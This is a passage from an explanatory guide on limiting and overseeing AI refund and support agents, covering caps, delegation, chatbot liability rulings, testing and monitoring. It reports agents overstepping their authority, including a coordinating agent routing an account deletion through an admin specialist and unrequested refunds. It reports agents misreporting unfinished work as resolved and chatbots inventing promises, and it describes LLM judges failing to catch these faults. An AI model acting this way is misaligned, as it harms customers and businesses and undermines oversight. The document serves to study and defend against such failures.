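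When the models had only a generic prompt and the tool descriptions, they paid a refund in 54 of the 60 runs. Specialist support agents with written instructions did far better, handling 54 to 57 of 60 correctly, although nothing would have stopped them from paying the full $1,200. With a $500 cap outside the model, no larger refund went through, but an agent tried to exceed the cap in only one run.

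The models often made a bad decision that the cap allowed. In nine of the 60 capped runs, they paid $500 that the customer hadn't asked for or agreed to accept instead. The specialist agents did the same in six runs. The models seem to have treated the limit as an amount to offer, so a retailer that sets a cap of $50 should watch for unexplained payments of exactly $50.

A second scenario tested the order of steps. After a service outage, the agent had to open a ticket, offer a 30-day extension and then offer a 50% credit before it could pay a refund. Without enforcement, refunds went out too early in 5 to 18 of 30 runs, depending on the set-up. When software blocked the refund until the earlier steps were complete, no refund went out early in 60 runs. The software blocked an attempt in 20 of those runs, and in 14 of them the model then completed the steps and paid a valid refund. In the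 other six runs, the customer would have been stuck, so the retailer should escalate a case if a blocked agent doesn't recover.

This kind of rule would help because the agents tend to issue refunds before checking what happened. The retailer can keep the refund tool locked until the agent has looked up the courier's record and the customer has answered both questions about the damage. However, the lock can't ensure that the agent uses the answers well.

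### Four tests for one action

The delegation envelope from Armesto and Kolb's *Toward a Science of Intent* can organise these checks, because it requires an action to pass all four of its tests, which cover meaning, evidence, method and authority. The paper's main example is an employee who asks to rebook a trip because a vendor has moved a meeting.

| Test | What the agent needs | If it fails |
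|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The traveller, the trip, the new meeting time and a flight that arrives before it | Ask |
| Evidence | The current booking, the current travel policy and seat data less than 15 minutes old | Fetch current data |
| Method | Look up the booking, check the policy, search for flights and compare fares before holding a seat | Go back to the missing step |
| Authority | A domestic trip in the same cabin, for at most $200 extra | Escalate |

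Suppose the old ticket cost $310 and a suitable flight costs $460. The increase is $150, so if the other tests pass, the agent may hold the seat and draft a message to the traveller. At an increase of $195 it should ask, because that is close to the limit, and at $240 it must escalate. If the increase is $150 but the seat data is 40 minutes old, the action fails the evidence test. A manager's approval wouldn't help, because the price may have changed, so the agent needs to search again.

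The required certainty rises with the severity of the action. Suppose the employee has two trips that week and the agent is 95% sure which one she means. A company that requires 90% certainty for holding a seat and 99% for buying a ticket would let the agent hold the seat but not buy the ticket. Software can settle most of the other tests by looking things up, so the uncertainty here is mainly about what the employee meant. In the lamp case, the uncertainty is mainly about the evidence, since no database records the lamp's condition on arrival.

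Armesto and Kolb also show that making any of the four tests stricter can only shrink the envelope, as long as the agent's possible actions stay the same. Adding a tool breaks that condition, so if the retailer tightens its refund rules and adds a store-credit tool on the same day, the agent may end up with more freedom than before.

Armesto and Kolb, executives at a software company, call the envelope a conceptual framework and report no experiments. Nobody has tested it in a deployed system. They predict that the size and stability of an agent's envelope, and how well the agent keeps to it, will explain success in practice better than the accuracy of the agent's answers. They acknowledge that an authorised action can still be wrong. If the retailer's policy treats honest customers badly, an agent can pass all four tests and still treat them badly.

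### Steps that are harmless one at a time

Two actions can each pass all four tests and still do harm together. If the travel software applied the $200 limit to each flight separately, an extra $150 on the way out and another $150 on the way back would both pass, and the trip would cost $300 more. In the lamp case, the agent may send a replacement or refund $45, but a customer who gets both has received $90 for one lamp. The check on each action therefore has to account for earlier actions on the same order.

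Combining steps can also make an action permissible. Armesto and Kolb point out that a supervisor may approve a whole workflow containing steps the agent couldn't otherwise take. If the retailer's owner approves a recall of the lamp with the faulty switch, the agent can refund even buyers who report no damage.

To limit repeated small refunds, the software has to keep its counts outside the chat, because a new chat starts with an empty history. It should count refunds per order as well as per customer, because someone who opens a second account escapes the customer limit of two payments in 90 days but not a limit on the order. If the connection fails after a payment but before the confirmation, the agent may try again and accidentally pay $45 twice. The retailer can prevent this by giving each refund an identifier, so that the payment system ignores a second request with the same one.

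Agents running in parallel can also exceed a shared limit even if each one checks it first. Suppose the retailer's agents have paid out $1,940 of the day's $2,000 limit, and agents in 20 chats each check whether they can issue a $45 refund at the same moment. Each agent sees $60 left and issues the refund. The retailer pays out another $900, bringing the day's total to $2,840, although each check was correct when it ran.

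The software has to approve a payment and subtract it from the total in a single step. The first refund then leaves $15, and the other 19 cases go to a person. If a payment fails, the software adds the amount back. The retailer could instead give each of 20 agents its own budget of $100 a day. That requires no coordination, but some agents would run out while others had money left.

A detailed history doesn't solve this by itself. The monitor from Palumbo and colleagues tracks which earlier events may have influenced an action. Two simultaneous refunds in separate chats don't influence each other, so neither appears in the other's history. The retailer would have to give the monitor the shared total as a separate fact.

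### Agents that delegate to other agents

An agent may also hand part of a task to another agent, for example by asking a warehouse agent to send the new lamp. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that an agent should pass on only the permissions that the smaller task requires. The warehouse agent would get permission to send one lamp to one address today, but not to issue refunds.

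In one simulation by Stettler and colleagues, a user in a support chat asked the agent to delete some accounts, claiming that a manager had approved it verbally. The coordinating agent could call on four specialists, one of which had administrator powers. It passed work to that specialist in 30 of 60 runs, and three of those ended with the accounts deleted. No accounts were deleted when the researchers made the administrator specialist unavailable to support chats.

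If a refund agent with a $50 limit can call on three others that each have their own $50 limit, the four can spend $200 on one complaint. Any amount the first agent passes on should therefore come out of its own limit. The simplest way to enforce this is to send every payment through the same check, whichever agent asks for it.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind add that delegating should require a separate permission, since an agent may handle refunds well and still be a poor judge of which other agents to trust. If an agent starts behaving suspiciously, the company should be able to cancel every permission along the delegation chain at once. They also want companies to check that many individually sensible permissions aren't unsafe in combination.

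Supervision gets harder as the chain of delegation grows. If agent A delegates to B, and B delegates to C, A often can't observe C directly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B monitor C and send A a signed report, though they support this with argument and not an experiment. A signature can prove that the report came from B, but A still depends on how carefully B checked C's work. The meaning of a message can also change as agents pass it on. After two handovers, "the customer says the lamp arrived broken" can become "the lamp arrived broken", and the last agent has no reason to question it. Passing on the original messages with the request reduces that risk.

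### Promises outside the refund tool

A cap on the refund tool doesn't limit what the agent writes, so the agent can still tell a customer "we'll refund you $200" without using the tool. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, describes a case from a social-media post by the owner of a small British business. A customer reportedly spent an hour talking the shop's chatbot into an 80% discount, received a code and placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The shop's system rejected the code, so the limit held. But the customer paid a deposit anyway and put the code in the order comments, and the owner had to cancel the order, return the deposit and explain.

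The best-known ruling on such statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week but received no refund, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

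Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

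Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed him reasonable care as a customer, and its chatbot gave misleading information because the airline hadn't taken that care. Moffatt reasonably relied on the information and lost money. The remedy is to put the customer where he would have been without the misleading statement, not to make the company keep a promise.

### Apparent authority

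Another doctrine might require that. Under apparent authority, which some countries call ostensible authority, an agent can bind a company without the company's actual permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the conditions: the company's own words or conduct must have represented to an outsider that the agent has authority, and the outsider must have reasonably relied on that.

The difference could matter to the retailer. Suppose its agent promises a customer $200 for the $45 lamp she has already bought. She might recover nothing under negligent misrepresentation, because she lost nothing by believing the promise. Under apparent authority, the retailer might owe her the whole $200 if the promise also meets the other requirements of a contract.

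Hinojosa argues for applying the doctrine to chatbots. The company chooses the chatbot, sets its procedures and can monitor it, while the customer sees an official service channel and cannot find out what its limits are. If companies could disown their chatbots' promises, they would save money on staff and leave customers to pay for the mistakes. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) notes that anything a company does to present a chatbot as an official channel makes it more likely that the chatbot can bind the company.

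The main legal objection is that apparent authority requires an agent in the legal sense. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems can't be agents under common law. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) explains that an agent has to consent to the role and software can't, so a bot is only a tool, but it concludes that the company is responsible for what the tool does. McDermott thinks courts could apply the doctrine by analogy even if a chatbot isn't technically an agent. The objection therefore affects the legal basis for liability more than the outcome.

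One objection is that liability would make companies slow to adopt chatbots or lead them to overspend on compliance. Hinojosa replies that liability would encourage companies to build more accurate chatbots. Companies are also protected from the most absurd promises, because customers must show that they relied on a promise reasonably. A customer who spends an hour pushing a chatbot to raise a discount to 80% has a weak claim to have done so. Relying on a 90-day deadline for applications is easier to defend, because it sounds like an ordinary rule.

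### Rulings since Air Canada

Later courts have not settled whether apparent authority applies. In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ruled against Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company whose chatbot had described its two managing directors as specialists in aesthetic medicine. The company's website had never made that claim, according to the judgment, which the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published. The law firm Härting explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court. The case concerned misleading advertising, so the court didn't have to decide whether a chatbot's promise is binding.

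The Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled for a company whose AI app had promised a user money. The user had asked the general-purpose app about a university and received a wrong campus address. The app insisted that the address was right, offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing in that court. The user did, for 9,999 yuan. According to City News Service, the court reasoned that AI has no legal capacity and so can't express an intention that the law recognises. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG reports that the January 2026 judgment is final, and stresses that providers still need to give users clear warnings.

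The Hangzhou case offers the retailer little reassurance. A general-purpose app has no obvious reason to compensate people for wrong addresses, but a retailer's service agent is there to settle refunds, so customers have better reason to believe its offers.

As of June 2026, DLA Piper had found no similar decision in the United States. California's AB 316, passed in 2025, prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. In KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*, the head of Utah's consumer protection division said that "the chatbot did it" won't excuse deceptive practices. A retailer would be wise to assume that any plausible promise its agent makes may cost it money.

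### Checking messages before they go out

Messages that commit the retailer to something therefore need a check before they go out, just as payments do. Armesto and Kolb treat drafting and sending as separate actions, so an agent may be allowed to write a message but not to send it. The retailer can require the agent to record every offer through a tool that applies the limits, and then compare each outgoing message with the recorded offer.

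This comparison matters because models don't always record what they offer. When Stettler and colleagues tested the first step of the outage policy, the main failure was that models described the extension to the customer without using the tool that records it. The customer would then have expected 30 extra days that weren't in the company's systems.

Simple software can find "$200" in a draft, but a language model is needed to recognise that "we'll make sure you're not out of pocket" may also be a promise. Air Canada's chatbot mentioned a deadline but no amount, so statements about rights and deadlines should come word for word from text the retailer has approved.

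Suppose the 10,000 monthly disputes produce 50,000 messages, 100 of which contain an unauthorised promise. A check that catches 90% of those lets ten through. If it wrongly blocks 1% of the other messages, it raises about 500 false alarms, which would cost $3,000 a month if people reviewed them all. The agent should therefore rewrite a blocked message first, and escalate to a person only if the second draft also fails.

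The retailer will usually do best to honour the small promises that slip through. Keeping a mistaken promise to refund $45 costs $45, while breaking it costs about $46 in lost business and reviewer time, not counting any legal claim. These payments should count towards the customer's limit, or people will have a reason to look for mistakes. The retailer could also state beside the chat that an offer is valid only once it appears in the customer's account. That might make it less reasonable to rely on a mistaken promise, although Hinojosa argues that courts shouldn't let companies escape liability through standard disclaimers.

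### Signed payment mandates

Payment companies and AI developers are building a more exact way to state what an agent may spend. Wagman's opinion article in Fortune, *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses a cryptographically signed mandate to record what a user asked for and approved. The signature stops matching if anyone alters the text, so changing a $50 limit to $500 would be detectable. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which came out in November 2026, still asks a person to approve every purchase. Wagman expects people to approve the original instruction instead of each purchase, which would make the mandate's wording much more important.

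Signed permissions could also reduce disputes over apparent authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues that outsiders who can verify what an agent may do have less need to rely on appearances. This would work best when the customer also uses an agent, which could check the retailer's signed limit before accepting an offer. Customers without an agent are unlikely to inspect a digital signature themselves.

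Wagman's example shows how little a spending limit covers. Someone asks an agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts an offer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags. Every payment was authorised, and every seller delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman wants mandates to include priorities, acceptable trade-offs and conditions for asking the user, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Software can enforce that condition if the seller labels its fares correctly, but it would have more trouble enforcing a vague preference such as "a hotel we'd like".

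The retailer could sign a mandate for one refund of up to $50, made to the original card by Friday. Its payment provider could then verify each of those terms without trusting the agent. But a refund to a customer who dropped the lamp herself could also meet all of them.

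## Testing the agent and changing its limits

Software can stop the retailer's agent from paying $200 for a $45 lamp, but it can't ensure that the agent pays the right customers. The owner has to test the agent's decisions before release and keep checking them afterwards. The owner should use the results to decide whether to change the agent's limits.

### Cases on both sides of each limit

The most informative test cases are close to a limit, because an agent that correctly escalates a $900 claim may still mishandle one for $51. Under the retailer's instructions for goods that arrive broken, changing one fact should be enough to change what the agent does.

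| Fact that changes | Agent should settle | Agent should escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the item | $49 | $51 |
| Day on which the customer writes | 44 | 45 |
| Payments to her in the past 90 days | One | Two |
| Times she has rejected the same offer | One | Two |
| Courier's record | Confirms her delivery date | Shows that the parcel went back to the warehouse |

An agent that escalated everything would handle every case in the right-hand column correctly, so the tests must also count needless escalation as an error. A customer who returns an unopened $400 wardrobe on day 12 should get her refund without a reviewer. Other cases must go to a person however small the sum, such as when a $12 vase has cut the customer's hand. In some of the injury tests, the customer should mention the injury only in passing, in a friendly message about something else.

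Arora and colleagues want teams to derive tests from the delegation policy instead of improvising them later. For their hospital agent, the tests would cover attempts to cross between tiers and how a case reaches a clinician. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to turn a policy into tests automatically, so someone at the retailer has to write the right answer for each test case.

An agent should make the same decision whenever the facts are the same, however they are presented. A tester can check this by presenting the same facts in broken English, in an angry tone, or under a name that suggests a different sex or nationality. Because models often decide the same return differently from one run to the next, the tester also has to repeat the original message unchanged for comparison. If decisions differ in 20% of pairs of identical messages and 22% of pairs in which one message is reworded,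 the agent is inconsistent but the wording hardly matters. If they differ in 40% of the reworded pairs, the wording is affecting the decisions.

Repeating a test also exposes faults that appear only sometimes. An agent that mishandles a case one time in five will pass a single run 80% of the time, but ten runs in a row only 11% of the time.

### What a clean result proves

If the agent breaches a limit in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent tests find no breach is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a breach rate of 1%, 300 tests find no breach about 5% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, *n* tests without a breach rule out only rates above about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 tests.

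| Tests, all clean | Breach rate still possible | Breaches a month in 10,000 disputes | Cost if people check each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | $1,800 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | $18,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | $180,000 |

Using code to check whether a payment exceeded $50 costs a few cents, but a person has to judge whether a refusal was fair. If software can enforce a limit, blocking breaches costs less than proving that they are rare.

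The table applies only if the tests resemble the disputes customers bring. Cases near a limit are harder than average, so the agent's failure rate on them doesn't predict its failure rate in use. But random cases miss rare problems. If 20 of the 10,000 disputes involve an injury, a random sample of 300 will contain fewer than one of them on average, so the owner needs a separate set of injury cases.

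If an agent breaches its limits once in 300 tests, its true breach rate could be as high as about 1.6%. If the owner then corrects the instructions and reruns the same 300 tests, a clean result is much weaker evidence than one from new tests, because the correction targeted a case in the set. The owner should keep some cases hidden from whoever writes the instructions.

### Faults behind a correct refund

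An agent can refund the right sum to the right customer without checking whether the company owed it. If the agent skips that check again, it may pay someone who had no claim. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured how well a language model acting as a judge notices such faults.

The test used a simulated support desk with a written procedure. The agent had to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, refund the exact amount or escalate, and reply. A scripted agent that always followed the procedure produced 100 clean runs. Software then inserted one fault at a time into similar runs, producing 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six kinds of fault. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small model from 2024, judged all 400 runs twice, once given only the customer's request and the final reply, and once given every step with instructions to check each one.

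| Fault in the run | Flagged when the judge saw only the request and reply | Flagged when it checked each step |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds that leave the reply unchanged, such as paying without checking eligibility | 55% | 100% |
| Stopping too early | 100% | 96% |
| An invented promise in the reply | 50% | 18% |
| None | 33% | 0% |

The 55% does not show that the judge can tell these runs from clean ones. The reply in each was identical to the one in the matching clean run, so the judge flagged both or neither. Its flags depended on the type of case. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs that involved late returns, non-refundable items or someone else's order.

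Mohammadi therefore subtracts the judge's flag rate on the matching clean runs from its flag rate on the faulty ones. For the four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged, the difference is zero. An owner choosing a checking tool should ask for this difference, because a tool that flags every run also catches every fault. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model in the study, flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

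The judge did not reliably check the promises even when it checked the steps. It caught an invented apology voucher in all eight runs that contained one, but caught the other three invented sentences only once in 42 runs. In one run, the reply mentioned cancelling a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records, and the judge approved the reply with 92% confidence. The retailer therefore still needs its separate check that compares outgoing messages with recorded offers.

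The judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but with so few runs, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. If 500 of the retailer's 10,000 disputes contained faults, the judge would find about 430 of them at its measured detection rate. At a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, it would also flag about 340 sound decisions, and nearly half of the reviewers' follow-up work would be wasted.

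Testing with inserted faults also overstated how well the judge catches an agent's own mistakes. When Qwen2.5 14B ran the desk itself in 60 cases, simple checks in code found 13 faulty runs, and the agent had stopped too early in all of them. The step-checking judge flagged only six. A current model would probably catch more, but no model can tell from a reply that an eligibility check is missing if the reply doesn't mention the check.

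Eight fixed rules, run as code without a model, caught every fault of four kinds and raised no false alarms on the clean runs, but they missed invented promises and one kind of wrong lookup. Taking a majority vote of three model judgements tripled the time with no measurable gain. These results support the retailer's use of code for any step it can check against its records.

### What to measure in use

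After release, the owner needs measures that cover the customers who never reach a reviewer.

| Measure | How the retailer finds it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong grants | People recheck a random sample of payments | The records may not expose a false story |
| Wrong refusals | People recheck a random sample of refusals | Customers who give up leave no complaint |
| Needless escalations | Reviewers mark cases that the instructions already settled | Busy reviewers may mark too many |
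| Missed escalations | People search settled cases for triggers | The reviewers' queue contains none of them |
| Reversals by reviewers | Software compares the agent's recommendation with the reviewer's first decision | Few reversals may mean a good agent or passive reviewers |
| Spending per case | Software adds up refunds, goods and credit | Dearer products raise it too |
| Differences between groups | Analysts compare similar claims from different customers | The groups may have different problems |

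Planted bad recommendations help to separate a good agent from passive reviewers.

The random checks on one payment in ten already cover about 200 of the agent's 2,000 monthly payments, but they don't cover refusals. The agent refuses about 2,000 claims a month under clear rules, and if one customer in ten asks for a fresh decision, nobody reviews the other 1,800. Rechecking 100 of those costs $600. If five are wrong, the best estimate is 90 wrong refusals a month, or $3,600 in lost business, although the true number could be from about 30 to 200. The owner may add checks on large or suspicious cases, but must count them separately, because including them would make the error rate look worse than it is.

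Detecting differences between groups requires larger samples. If the agent pays 90% of claims in fluent English and 80% of similar claims in broken English, 100 claims from each group give only weak evidence of a real gap. With 400 from each, chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the retailer doesn't know its customers' nationality or age, the reworded test cases are the better way to look for bias.

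### When the escalation rate becomes a target

Each avoided review saves $6, so a manager may want the agent to escalate 10% of disputes instead of 15%. That would remove 500 reviews a month and save $3,000. But if those 500 are $45 claims with an even chance of being valid, paying them all would cost an expected $11,250, and refusing them all would cost $10,000 in lost business.

The target can change the agent's behaviour even if it isn't in the instructions. Staff who test several versions of the instructions and keep the one with the fewest escalations may select an agent that asks fewer questions. An agent that doesn't ask a customer when she opened the parcel will seldom discover that her account conflicts with the courier's record. In seven of the faulty runs that Mohammadi's step-checking judge missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and wrote a reply that sounded as if it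 had resolved the case. A dashboard would count all seven as cases settled without a person.

A lower escalation rate is an improvement when a new rule covers cases that used to go to reviewers because no rule applied. The rate can also fall because the agent fails to escalate cases it should, which the owner can detect by checking whether missed escalations in the random sample rise as total escalations fall. It is safer to set a target for wrong decisions than for the escalation rate.

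### How conduct drifts

An agent that passed every test may behave differently after a change to its model, instructions, tools or memory. Mohammadi took the judge that saw only the request and reply, and reran it with the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model. The judge repeated only 289 of its 400 decisions. Arora and colleagues want every model upgrade tested for accuracy and for how it behaves at the tier boundaries and escalation conditions, because a more accurate model may still escalate the wrong cases.

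Memory can change how an agent behaves without any update to the agent itself. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with memories that mixed correct and misleading entries. Bad memories can make an agent too generous or too strict. In one of the paper's categories, the overgeneralised refund, an agent remembers full refunds for lost parcels and extends them to customers who signed for their goods. In another, an agent reads forum posts about dishonest customers and recommends declining refund-only requests from anyone who returns more than 15% of purchases.

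Each case had three rounds of related requests, and the agent's answers went into its memory after each round. In half the tests, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution. Xie and colleagues report that with this biased feedback, the share of unsafe answers rose from 71.6% in the first round to 84.9% in the second and 87.8% in the third. Averaging their detailed results gives about 75% for the first round, so the rise was probably nearer 12 points than 16. Without the feedback, the share did not clearly rise.

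These rates don't predict how often an ordinary agent fails, because the researchers deliberately filled the memories with misleading material. All nine models also now have successors. The effect of memory depended on the task. When models answered questions, removing the memory cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe answers in the first round from 67% to 27%. When models acted through tools, as a refund agent does, the two tested without memory did about as badly as they had with it.

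Safety instructions reduced unsafe answers to questions in the first round from 76% to 56%, but barely helped in the tool tasks. A tool that let the model correct its own memories generally worked better. The retailer's simpler remedy is to have its agent delete its notes when a dispute closes. If the owner later lets the agent keep lessons, a person should approve each one as a change to the policy.

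The benchmark also counts automatic refunds for very small claims as a fault. The retailer's own calculation supports paying plausible claims under $7 without review, but in that case the owner has compared the costs and capped the total. An agent that adopted the practice from a few remembered cases would not have compared the costs or set a cap.

Rerunning a fixed set of cases every week helps the owner find out why the agent's decisions have changed. If the agent starts paying more live claims but decides the fixed cases as before, the customers have probably changed. If its decisions on the fixed cases have also changed, the owner should look for a change in the agent.

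### Whether experience justifies looser approval

People tend to give agents more freedom as they get used to them. In Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy in practice, new users of the company's programming agent, Claude Code, let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with long experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had partly replaced approving each step with watching and stepping in.

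That may be reasonable in programming, where a failed test or a broken page often exposes a mistake within minutes. But the figures don't show that the experienced users judged the risk correctly. People whose agent caused trouble may have stopped using it, and some of the others may have tired of clicking "approve".

Refund mistakes seldom come to light that way, so a year without visible problems proves little. The retailer also can't interrupt a refund the way a programmer interrupts an agent, because nobody watches the chats. It should therefore decide whether to widen a limit based on how many cases have been checked, not how many months have passed.

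### A procedure for changing a limit

Arora and colleagues also want the delegation policy to state acceptance thresholds for changes, and in their hospital example a new model needs clinical approval. The retailer could use these rules:

| Question | To widen a limit | To narrow a limit |
|---|---|---|
| What evidence? | Enough checked cases to show that errors are rarer than the new limit can bear | One serious breach, or a reasonable suspicion |
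| How large a step? | One limit and one type of claim, for half of the cases at first | As far as the problem requires |
| Who signs? | The owner and a separate risk owner | Any manager on duty, who tells the owner the same day |
| What reverses it? | A threshold set beforehand, a change of model, or three months without renewal | A known cause, a correction and clean tests on new cases |

For example, the owner may want to raise the limit for broken goods from $50 to $75. When a review costs $6, the agent should pay $75 claims without review only if at least 92% of those it would pay are valid. The owner can't judge this from the agent's record on smaller claims, because dishonest customers choose amounts to suit the limit. But claims between $50 and $75 already go to reviewers, so the owner can test the agent on them with little extra work. The agent records what it would do with each claim,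 and the reviewers decide without seeing the agent's decision.

Suppose the agent would have paid 300 of these claims. If reviewers find 288 valid, or 96%, the true share is very probably above 93%, and the owner can go ahead. If they find 282 valid, or 94%, the true share could be below 91%, and the owner should wait for more cases.

The agent then starts paying a random half of the claims it would accept, while the other half still go to reviewers. If there are 100 such claims a month, it can pay at most $3,750 a month under the new limit. The reviewers will see from their half whether false claims increase once customers notice the change. The owner shouldn't change the model or the instructions during this trial, or nobody will know which change caused a problem.

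Narrowing the agent's limit has to be quicker, but it also gives reviewers more work. If a cut from $50 to $20 sends 1,000 more claims a month to people, reviewing them takes 167 hours. The three reviewers have 375 hours and already use about 283. The owner therefore needs to know beforehand who can help them, or an emergency cut will leave honest customers waiting.

### What the FCA expects firms to show

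Financial firms also need this kind of evidence for their regulator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November, covering financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), firms must show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks those systems create, and which controls can manage the risks in real time and under stress. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplies the AI.

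These expectations add to existing duties. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) lists governance, monitoring what happens to customers, and putting things right where necessary. The FCA had already published examples of good and poor practice in October, and LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries a law firm's analysis, advises firms to be ready to prove how they meet them. None of this sets a standard for passing, so each firm has to choose its own tests and defend them.

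Firms also have to prepare for customers who send their own agents. Albu reports that a firm should work out how to recognise such an agent, what the customer has consented to, and what the agent may do. The firm should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders.

Widening an agent's authority can change its legal position. Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that some products will need the FCA's authorisation at launch and others will come to need it later. The retailer's refund agent probably wouldn't need it, but if the agent also arranged loans for customers, it might be carrying out credit broking, which is on the regulator's list. Whoever approves a wider limit should therefore check whether the new task is regulated.

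The FCA's reference to stress is useful to the retailer even though the guidance isn't aimed at refund desks. In a rehearsal on a copy of its system, the retailer could submit 500 false $49 claims in one morning, all with stories that fit the records. The $2,000 daily limit would stop the agent after 40 payments and send the other 460 claims to people. Three reviewers can together handle about 110 cases a day if they do nothing else, so some 240 claims would still be waiting at the two-day deadline. The system would then start paying them, because the retailer automatically pays unanswered claims under $50. Each rule is sensible alone, but together they would allow payment of false claims that the daily limit had held back, so the owner should suspend automatic payment of overdue claims whenever the agent reaches its daily limit.
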